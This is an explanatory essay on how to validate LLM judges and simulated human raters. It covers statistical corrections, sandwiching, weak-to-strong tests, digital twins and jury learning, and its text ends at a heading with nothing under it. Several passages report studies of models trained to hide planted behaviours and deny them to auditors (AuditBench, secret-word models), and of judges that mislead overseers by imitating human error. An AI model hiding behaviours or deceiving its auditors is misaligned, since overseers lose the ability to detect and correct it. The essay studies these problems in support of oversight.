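Correcting by error rates is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure how often the judge errs and discards the direct evidence that 40 of 400 random answers were bad. But the labeled cases don't have to be a random sample of the answers under study. A developer could measure the error rates on a collection with extra bad answers, as long as the judge errs at the same rates on the answers under study. This makes it the natural method to try on unreadable states, where a random human-labeled sample is impossible, but the developer can't check whether the error rates are the same there.

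### At most half the labels

The tuned method does about as well with 400 human labels as people alone would do with 640. Unlimited judge labels would raise the 640 only to about 656. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated system gets its task right, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores, random samples and a judge that is right at least half the time.

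If a system fails on 1% of questions and a judge errs on 1%, about half of the judge's flags are wrong even in the best case, where it catches every failure and all its errors are false alarms. The gain is at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Under the theorem's assumption, ρ² can't exceed one half.

In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was somewhat larger when judges gave probabilities, but it stayed below two for systems at least as good as the judge.

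The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the evaluated system could in principle make each human label as useful as up to ten. Developers of the newest models often can't assume they have such a judge, so the number of human labels they need is still within a factor of two of what it was before.

### What two newer methods guarantee

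Developers sometimes need a decision rather than an estimate, such as whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that limits the chance of approving a system that should fail. The test calculates the share of answers the judge would flag if the system's failure rate were exactly at that limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

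Suppose the limit for bad medical answers is 15%. At that rate the judge would flag 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 22%, of answers. For a 5% risk of wrongly approving the system, the margin in this example is about 2.6 percentage points, so the system passes only if the judge flags less than 19.4%. The judge flagged 18%, so the system passes.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the risk to 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, though they call this a finite-sample guarantee. The theorem assumes that both samples are drawn at random from the same population and that the human labels are correct. Developers must also choose the judge using separate data, because picking the judge that does best on the 400 answers would make its error rates look lower than they are.

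The test doesn't always beat human labels alone. By Feng and colleagues' criterion, a judge that catches 90% of failures in a system that fails 10% of the time is worth using only if its false positive rate is about 6% or lower. In most of their experiments, prediction-powered methods were better than the test at recognizing safe systems. Feng and colleagues accept this because their test lets developers see how the judge errs, which can help them choose a better one.

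Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more accurate estimates from few human labels. They look for the failure rate and the judge's true and false positive rates that together best explain all the labels, but restrict the judge's two rates to plausible ranges. These ranges come from the human-labeled sample and narrow as it grows. They prevent a small, unrepresentative sample from producing implausible estimates of the judge's rates.

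The restriction makes the estimates less variable but can also bias them. If a fixed bound excludes the true rate, the bias remains however many labels the developer collects. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, which should miss the true rate about one time in four. In their experiments, average squared error still fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they let the judge's error rates differ between its more and less confident judgments. But their mathematical analysis covers fixed values for the judge's rates, not ranges estimated from the same data, so the evidence for the method as they use it is mainly experimental.

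### When the check finds no errors

Suppose people check 300 random verdicts and find no mistakes. If the judge's error rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the population the sample came from, so a sample of 300 short English conversations doesn't bound the error rate on month-long agent records.

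Usami, Hara and colleagues used the same calculation in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026). They showed judges pairs of identical answers, where the only right verdict is a tie. Two judges, each with two prompts, made no mistakes on 102 pairs, which gives an upper bound of 2.9% on the error rate for each combination of judge and prompt. Usami and colleagues caution that the bound assumes errors are independent and equally likely on every item, and that they used a fixed set of benchmark items rather than a random sample from real use.

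A program that always answered "tie" would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues checked whether the judges could pick the better of two different answers. With the stricter prompt, the judges chose correctly only 59% and 79% of the time, and neither met the researchers' standard. A judge can also have an acceptable overall error rate and still be nearly useless on one kind of item. In a larger test with 485 items, another judge met the overall standard, but with the stricter prompt it chose correctly on only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

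### Steady scores and hidden difficulties

Developers sometimes run a judge several times and treat stable scores as a sign of quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested this with 300 answers written by a small GPT-2 model. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges scored it three times each:

| | Same score all three times | Correlation with average human score | Average overscoring, in points |
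|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 |

The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so human disagreement can't explain the judges' poor results. The judges were small, old models, and stronger ones may do much better. But the experiment shows that repeating a judgment doesn't test whether it is right, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

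A judge can also match people fairly well on average but struggle with different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this using a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty, through the same curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses for preferences. Cong and colleagues used an extended version for ratings from 1 to 5:

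log [P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)] = quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for c + 1.

The model distinguishes low ratings caused by a poor summary from those caused by a strict rater, and predicts the rating each rater will give each summary. A summary counts as hard to judge if its actual ratings are far from these predictions, whether the summary is good or bad.

The researchers applied this to 1,600 news summaries, each rated on four criteria by eight people and 17 open language models. When they compared only the three human experts with the seven largest models, the two groups' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but their estimates of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. Some of this gap may be noise, because three raters give only a rough measure of difficulty. The differences between criteria are harder to attribute to noise. Using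 all the raters, Cong and colleagues classified 75% of items as hard for the models on consistency (whether the summary's facts match the article), compared with 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for people.

The largest of these judges had 14 billion parameters, so current leading models may not share their particular weaknesses. But the result suggests that developers shouldn't choose test cases only by what people find difficult, because they could miss the factual comparisons on which these judges were least predictable. Cong and colleagues could partly predict from features such as length and wording which items would be easy for people and hard for models, so developers could send more of those items to human reviewers.

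### What a validation report should disclose

A single agreement figure omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it. Chehbouni and colleagues propose that anyone using an LLM judge fill in five cards with 45 questions in all. The cards cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the trials that led to the final judge, the judge's exact setup, and the evidence that it works.

Many of the questions are about choices that would otherwise stay hidden. Users should explain where the cases came from, who the evaluation is for, and what their own background is. They should define the quality they are measuring, say what the criteria leave out and whose values they reflect, and consider whether anyone should measure it at all. They should also list the models and prompts they tried, and say whether they changed the criteria after seeing how the judge performed. For the final judge, they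 should give the model version, the date they accessed it, the full prompt structure, and how they computed the score.

For the results, Chehbouni and colleagues ask for baselines, breakdowns as well as averages, known limitations, and the harm that wrong verdicts could cause. The cards don't set a pass mark or prescribe a statistic. For a judge like the one in the medical example, a useful answer would include the size of the human sample and how the developer drew it, how often the human raters agreed with each other, both error rates with their margins of error, and the results for each important type of case.

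The cards also include a question about whether users have validated their criteria in the setting where they now apply them. A developer who tested a judge on written answers and then used it to score activations would have to answer no.

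## What evidence is possible where no person can judge?

People cannot judge activations, so developers have no human verdicts to compare with the judge's. They can still test the judge on cases where another source provides the answer, such as an expert, an answer key, whoever trained the network, a later event or a proof checker. They then have to decide how far the result applies to cases where no answer is available.

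### Supervising above one's own level

Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task where an AI model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the results afterward. The non-experts supervise a system that knows more than they do, and the experts reveal mistakes that such supervisors would normally never discover.

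In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU, or questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to skim. They could question a chatbot however they liked.

| | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
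| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model did alone. They asked it for definitions before asking the main question, restarted the conversation when they suspected an error, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story. But they also became too confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, yet only 81% of those answers were right. Without an answer key, the group would have considered all 84 questions settled.

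Bowman and colleagues made the tasks easier in one respect by showing participants the correct answer after each question. They also excluded one of the five participants on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% without the model, because the test requires people who lack the relevant skill.

A good result shows that a supervision method can bridge a gap of about that size on that kind of task. The timed reading test suggests how to adapt this to long records, since its "experts" were just people with more time. One team could spend a month reading an agent's record while another spent an hour supervising a judge of the same record. This wouldn't work for activations, which nobody understands however long they study them. Leike pointed out in his talk that sandwiching stops working once there is nobody more expert to pay.

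### From cases people can label to harder ones

In an easy-to-hard test, researchers train a model on cases that are easy to label, then test it on harder cases whose answers they know but left out of training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran such tests in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), using seven measures of difficulty, including school grade level. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. If this held generally, developers could train judge models on cases people can judge and worry less about the rest.

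Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got a less encouraging result. They used thousands of language models' results on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question is for such models. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on each group, and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighboring groups but much worse on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, training sometimes made a model worse.

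Both results may be right, because different things are hard for people and for models. In a set of competition math problems, the number of steps in the solution had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. Questions that people call hard therefore include many that are easy for models, and Kordi and colleagues think this made earlier results look too good. A developer who trains a judge on cases people find easy also doesn't know how their difficulty for the model compares with that of cases no person can judge. But the largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the models to answer questions rather than to judge answers. They cite a 2024 study in which reward models generalized from easy problems to hard ones even though models trained to solve the problems didn't always do so.

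Activations differ from text in form as well as difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that language models had more trouble applying a procedure in a new representation than applying it to more complex problems in a familiar one, although a two-stage training method helped considerably. Easy-to-hard results on text therefore probably overstate how well a judge would do on activations.

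Weak-to-strong tests also allow for mistakes in the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

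PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 0.5. The researchers found a PGR of about 0.5 when they trained GPT-4 on language tasks with labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that favored confident predictions raised the PGR to nearly 0.8.

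The strong model can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gain to differences in what the two models know. A strong model that starts at 60% could learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75% by combining the teacher's knowledge with its own. But Burns and colleagues got particularly poor results when the strong model had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is a reward model's job and the task most relevant to learned judges.

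Wen, Qiu and colleagues later gave a similar preference task to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, and their best method also worked on math and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only half a point, which was within the noise.

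The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those labels. They therefore used the labels indirectly to find methods that worked. A developer working on states no person can read would have no such score.

The weak model may not need to supply labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models criticized a stronger model's answers, and training on the criticism improved the stronger model on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. This suggests that a supervisor can be useful without being able to judge the whole task.

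Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used two tasks with no objective answer: writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments. A stronger language model served as the expert, and its scores defined success. For the experiment plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the writer and the judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Training the writer on the original judge's scores closed 39% of the gap between no training and training directly on the expert's scores. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written feedback, and updating it as the writer changed, closed the whole gap with a tenth as many expert reviews as direct training. For stories by the smaller Qwen3-8B, this method closed about 80% of the gap with as little as a twentieth as many reviews, and the whole gap with a third as many.

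A learned judge can therefore get much more use out of scarce expert feedback. But the method needed new expert reviews throughout training, which nobody could provide for activations. The experiment also treated the expert's scores as correct by definition, so it tested how well one model can learn another's judgment, not whether either judges stories well.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can know what a network contains without reading its activations if they put it there. They train a particular fact or flaw into the network, then test whether a judge can find it. This provides labels for the unreadable states themselves, which sandwiching and easy-to-hard tests don't.

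Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the prompts or the training data, so each model had to work it out from example hints. Asking directly for the word never worked. They then used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the computation into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. They made ten attempts per model. With one guess per attempt, they found the word at least once for 35% of the models, and with five guesses they found it for 75%. But another language model that read only the hints found the word for 95% of the models, so the test couldn't show that anyone needed to look at the activations.

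Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, followed this by planting three kinds of secret in models: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. As a control, they extracted the same kind of information from the original models, which had no planted secret. This generally didn't help a separate model guess the secret, so the useful signal came from the planting. But planting can also make a secret artificially easy to detect. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the activations toward the secret, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically good on the word models. The researchers fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated material to the training data.

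Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and an LLM judge decided whether any was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a helper model write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

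The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. They taught some models through documents describing the behavior and others through examples of it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the same 14 behaviors in the easiest combination and 22.2% in the hardest. Tools that read or changed activations helped on average in the easiest combination but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training. A success rate for one kind of planted flaw is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and weaker evidence about flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues think natural flaws may be harder to find, because narrow training tends to change a small and recognizable part of a network.

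Planting a behavior in a model can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, so a judge that finds nothing in one of the other six may be right.

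### Answers that have to fit together

Developers can also check a judge for contradictions without knowing the right answers. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and a negated version of each, and its answers contradict each other in 12 of the 100 pairs. One answer in each of those 12 pairs must be wrong, so at least 12 of the 200 answers, or 6%, are wrong.

Counting contradictions between a judge's answers gives a minimum error rate but no maximum. If a judge got all 200 answers wrong, its answers would never contradict each other, because a judge that wrongly labeled a plan safe would also wrongly answer "no" when asked whether the plan was unsafe.

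One method that Wen and colleagues' agents developed has the same limitation. It searched the strong model's activations for a pattern that gave confident and opposite results when the two answers in a comparison swapped places. Such a pattern separates the answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is better, so the method chose the interpretation that agreed more often with the weak model's labels. It reached a PGR of 0.93, so consistency can be very useful for training, but the method still needed rough labels to distinguish the truth from its opposite.

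Checking a judge's answers to related questions for consistency is good at catching careless judges, but much less useful against a judge that reproduces a coherent mistake. A judge that wrongly reports a diamond in the vault must also give matching answers about the weight on the pedestal and whether anyone entered the room, and each added question makes the false account harder to sustain. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the camera would, could still give matching answers easily, because a person fooled by the camera has a coherent picture of a vault that nobody has robbed.

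### Waiting to see what happens

When a later outcome can show whether a judge's verdict was right, developers can record the verdict and compare it with the outcome. For computer code, the wait may be a few seconds, because they can run the program.

Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI that used both planted flaws and outcomes. The researchers trained a model to criticize code, using bugs that people had inserted deliberately. It missed significantly fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT. The researchers then asked people to tell working from faulty model-written code, already sorted by test cases, without running anything. People were slightly more accurate on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been noise. Although the first test measured the critic's own accuracy and the second measured its value to people, the comparison is a reason not to rely on planted flaws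 alone.

For questions that take years to settle, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a model's judgment on research that finished after the model's training data ends. The model would see the early notes and data but not the conclusion. Because people already know the conclusion, researchers could check the model's answer without waiting years.

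Developers often see outcomes only for the plans the judge approves. Suppose it approves 900 plans and blocks 100. If nine of the approved plans go wrong, the failure rate for approved plans is 1%, but nobody learns how many of the blocked plans would have been fine. Developers could run some of the blocked plans in a closed test environment, if they can make one realistic enough. They can't do this when the outcome is the disaster they want to avoid. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

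An outcome may also be weak evidence about the state that the judge labeled. A system might plan to deceive its users and never get the chance, so its good behavior would seem to confirm the judge's mistaken label of "honest". People also have to observe the outcome correctly. In the vault, the camera would show a diamond whether the judge was right or the thief had left a good fake.

### Proofs that a program can check

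A formal proof can be far too long to read, but a small program can still check every step. In a proof checker such as Lean, this program is called the kernel. People only have to check the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms.

The statement is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A theorem about differences may not mean what a mathematician would expect, because subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of a useless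 result.

Researchers can test a learned judge on long proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose by comparing its verdicts with a proof checker's results on formal versions of the same proofs. If the checker accepts a faithful formal version, the original argument is almost certainly sound. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the original may be sound even if the formal version left out a step. To get reliable examples of bad proofs, researchers could insert errors into proofs or use attempted proofs of claims that have been formally disproved.

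The results would apply mainly to judging mathematics and some properties of software. Nobody has a formal definition of an honest plan or a harmful intention, so a checker can't label those.

### When the tests agree

In all of these tests of a learned judge, somebody knows the answer or can eventually find it out, but this may not be true of the cases that developers most want to label. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers can't directly measure how well a model generalizes to a task if they can't evaluate its performance on that task.

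Burns and colleagues describe two ways this could make weak-to-strong results too optimistic. First, a large model has probably learned little about how a small model makes mistakes, but it has learned a great deal about how people think, so a human supervisor may be easier to imitate, mistakes included. Second, the large model has also trained on text in which people perform similar tasks well, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out.

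The best reply is that the tests have different weaknesses. A judge that only predicts what people would say might do well on an easy-to-hard test, but it should fail to find a planted secret that people couldn't guess from the same information. Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, but tests based on working code don't rely on them. If a judge passes every test, a skeptic needs either a separate explanation for each success or one that covers them all.

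Agreement across several tests is weaker evidence if an unreliable judge could plausibly pass them all for the same reason. Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of being reliable on unreadable states. A reliable judge passes every test, and an unreliable one passes any given test 30% of the time. If an unreliable judge's results are independent across tests, a judge that passes four tests is 99.2% likely to be reliable. But suppose 20% of unreliable judges are right about everything people can find out and wrong about the rest. These judges pass every test, and the other unreliable judges pass each test 12.5% of the time, which keeps the overall pass rate for unreliable judges at 30%. A judge that passes four tests is then only 83% likely to be reliable, and the figure is still 83% after ten.

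Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about safety research. Ten papers may each provide evidence that a system is safe, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI models behave, they could all be wrong together. Learned judges are another possible source of shared error, because language models often do the grading. In AuditBench, an LLM judge decided whether the agent's guesses were right, and in Ye and Benton's experiments, a language model was the expert.

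Researchers can avoid some of these links by using graders from different model families, planting flaws in several ways, and including tests whose answers don't depend on human opinion. But these steps won't expose a judge that fails only where nobody can find out the answer. To be more confident that a judge doesn't fail this way, researchers would need either a way to evaluate more of those cases or enough understanding of how training generalizes to show that such judges are rare.

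## How closely do simulated raters match the people they stand for?

A simulated rater should reproduce people's answers, including their mistakes, so the standard for judging it is what those people actually say. When they can read the material, a developer can ask them and the simulator the same question and compare the answers.

The easiest way to build a simulated rater is to describe someone in a prompt, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who attends church weekly, and ask a language model to answer as she would. A longer prompt can include an interview with a real nurse or her answers to hundreds of other questions. Researchers call a simulation of one real person a digital twin. A developer with enough of a person's past ratings can also train a model to predict new ones, much as streaming services predict viewers' film ratings.

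### The average, the spread and the individual

Researchers can design a simulator to match a group's average opinion, the spread of opinion within the group, or each member's own answer. Matching the average is weak evidence that it also matches individual answers.

Suppose 100 nurses compare two answers, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. A simulator predicts A for 60 nurses picked at random and B for the rest. This matches the 60/40 split, but on average the simulator predicts A for only 36 of the 60 nurses who chose A and B for 16 of the 40 who chose B, so it is correct for 52 nurses. Tossing a coin for each nurse would be correct for 50 on average. Predicting A for everyone would be correct for 60, but would show no disagreement among the nurses.

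In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same point by imagining that someone shuffles the simulated answers among the people. The group's results stay the same, but the answers no longer contain any information about who said what.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts groups' survey answers well without interviews or individual training records. On questions held out of its training, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to move to a different option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for a method that used the national result. The simulator is useful for predicting how opinion divides within a group, but it can't distinguish two members of the same group.

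### Simulated annotators for training

Reward models usually learn from many people's pooled comparisons, so a simulator built to train them mainly needs to match the pooled judgments. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated annotators from several language models and prompts. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. For training, the researchers also reversed 25% of the simulated choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

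Across eleven systems, including some trained by different methods, the ranking from simulated training and evaluation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. A researcher could therefore have picked a good training method without paying crowdworkers.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as the simulated pool did, but was much more consistent than people were. With human feedback, long training eventually made the answers worse even as the reward model's scores rose. The simulated pool reproduced this decline but the single prompt didn't, so relying on the prompt would have led researchers to train for too long. Yet the single prompt was better for training a system for people to use. People preferred that system's answers to a reference model's 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the system trained on the more realistic pool. Simulating human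 inconsistency helps researchers study training methods, but it also passes the noise on to the trained system.

In robotics, "simulated ratings" often involve no model of a person. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, produced them by sorting a simulated robot's attempts into classes according to the task's built-in score. They also asked eight people to rate attempts at one or both of two tasks. These people used from 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar scores, but robots trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. However, the researchers measured success with the same built-in score that had produced the simulated ratings, so if someone had marked a robot down for moving awkwardly, that preference would have counted as noise.

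Chatbot users rarely write down what they think of an answer. Someone who gets a poor one may just rephrase the question. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators trained to produce a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. The conversations came from real users, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, inferred the thoughts and ratings from them.

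The researchers also tested the simulators on 909 other conversations that users had rated themselves. The simulators' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes that were only prompted to act as users. The simulators are therefore still a fairly rough guide to what users thought. When the researchers used one simulator's ratings as the reward for training a small assistant, the share of checklist requirements it met rose from 29% to 41%. A separate LLM judge gave about the same result but needed more than twice the computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the checklists, so the improvement shows that the assistant did better by Gemini's standards but isn't direct evidence that users were happier.

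### Digital twins and their originals

People don't always agree with themselves, so a fair test of a twin also asks the person again later. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, since revised with newer models, did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 of its questions, after removing material that overlapped too closely with them:

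| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The best twins here score 92% by that measure, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a twin closes. Twins based on demographic facts closed only about 5% of the gap, while those based on the interview and survey together closed about two thirds.

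The richer prompts also improved predictions of personality traits, but not of choices in five economic games played for real money. Predictions of how much people would share or contribute were no better than assuming everyone made the average choice. People's statements about themselves were apparently a better guide to their other statements than to their actions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results on new questions. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each. In an earlier test on this dataset, twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but the test didn't compare them with simpler predictions. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.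 They measured how far each twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale, and the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
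| All 500 or so earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Five hundred answers improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. For example, suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Their twins are each off by one point whether they predict 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.20 is low. In the nurse example, a simulator that matched the 60/40 split and had this correlation with the nurses' choices would predict 62 of them correctly, only two more than if it predicted A for everyone. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found was 0.23.

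The two studies measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. The results probably differ partly because the questions did. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A person's life story probably reveals less about how she would react to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm.

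Wang, Hunt and colleagues used the same dataset to check whether twins that reproduce an experiment's average result also predict individuals' answers. In one experiment, changing how a choice was framed shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same framing, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was only 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

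### Flattened groups

Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographic facts had only 70% of the real spread, compared with 87% for those based on interviews and survey answers. In the demographic simulations, attitudes also followed ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants and 0.38 in the richer simulations.

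A simulator can also answer the way outsiders imagine a group would, rather than the way its members do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to what group members wrote. When told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border.

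The researchers trace this to the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. A passage that mentions a blind person, for example, may well be by someone sighted. They also argue that training makes answers within a group too uniform by rewarding the likeliest wording. This seems less convincing, because a model scores best in ordinary language-model training when it reproduces the real mix of answers. Later training or the way developers sample answers may be a bigger cause.

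They found no misportrayal on narrower tasks such as labeling comments as toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers. That is somewhat reassuring about the use of simulated raters, which usually choose a label or a score. But a simulated rater that must also explain its choice has a task closer to the open-ended ones on which the models did badly.

### Choosing the jury

Even a perfect simulation of every rater wouldn't settle which raters should decide. In most training data, labels are set by majority vote, which gives the largest group of raters the most influence. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers make this choice openly. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A developer then decides how many seats on a jury go to annotators with particular characteristics. The system fills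 the seats with matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines them, repeating this with many different juries of the same composition.

Suppose 80% of the members of a religious minority would call a certain comment toxic, and 30% of other people would. On a 12-person jury with six minority members, an average of 55% would vote "toxic". With two minority members, the average would be 38%. If a majority decides, the comment is likely to be removed in the first case and kept in the second, although nobody's predicted opinion has changed.

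Data on how people vote cannot determine how many seats the minority should have on the jury. One developer might give the minority more seats because the comment is aimed at its members, while another might want the jury to reflect the whole population. Both choices are judgments about whose objections should count, and so is keeping the existing mix of annotators, even if nobody made that choice deliberately.

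Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. On average, these juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied. They changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The researchers' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary model that gives one rating for everyone.

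Modeling individuals avoids treating a group as if all its members agreed. But if a group has few annotators in the dataset, giving it many more seats makes the verdict depend heavily on the simulations of those few people, so errors in those simulations matter more.

### When simulated people count as evidence

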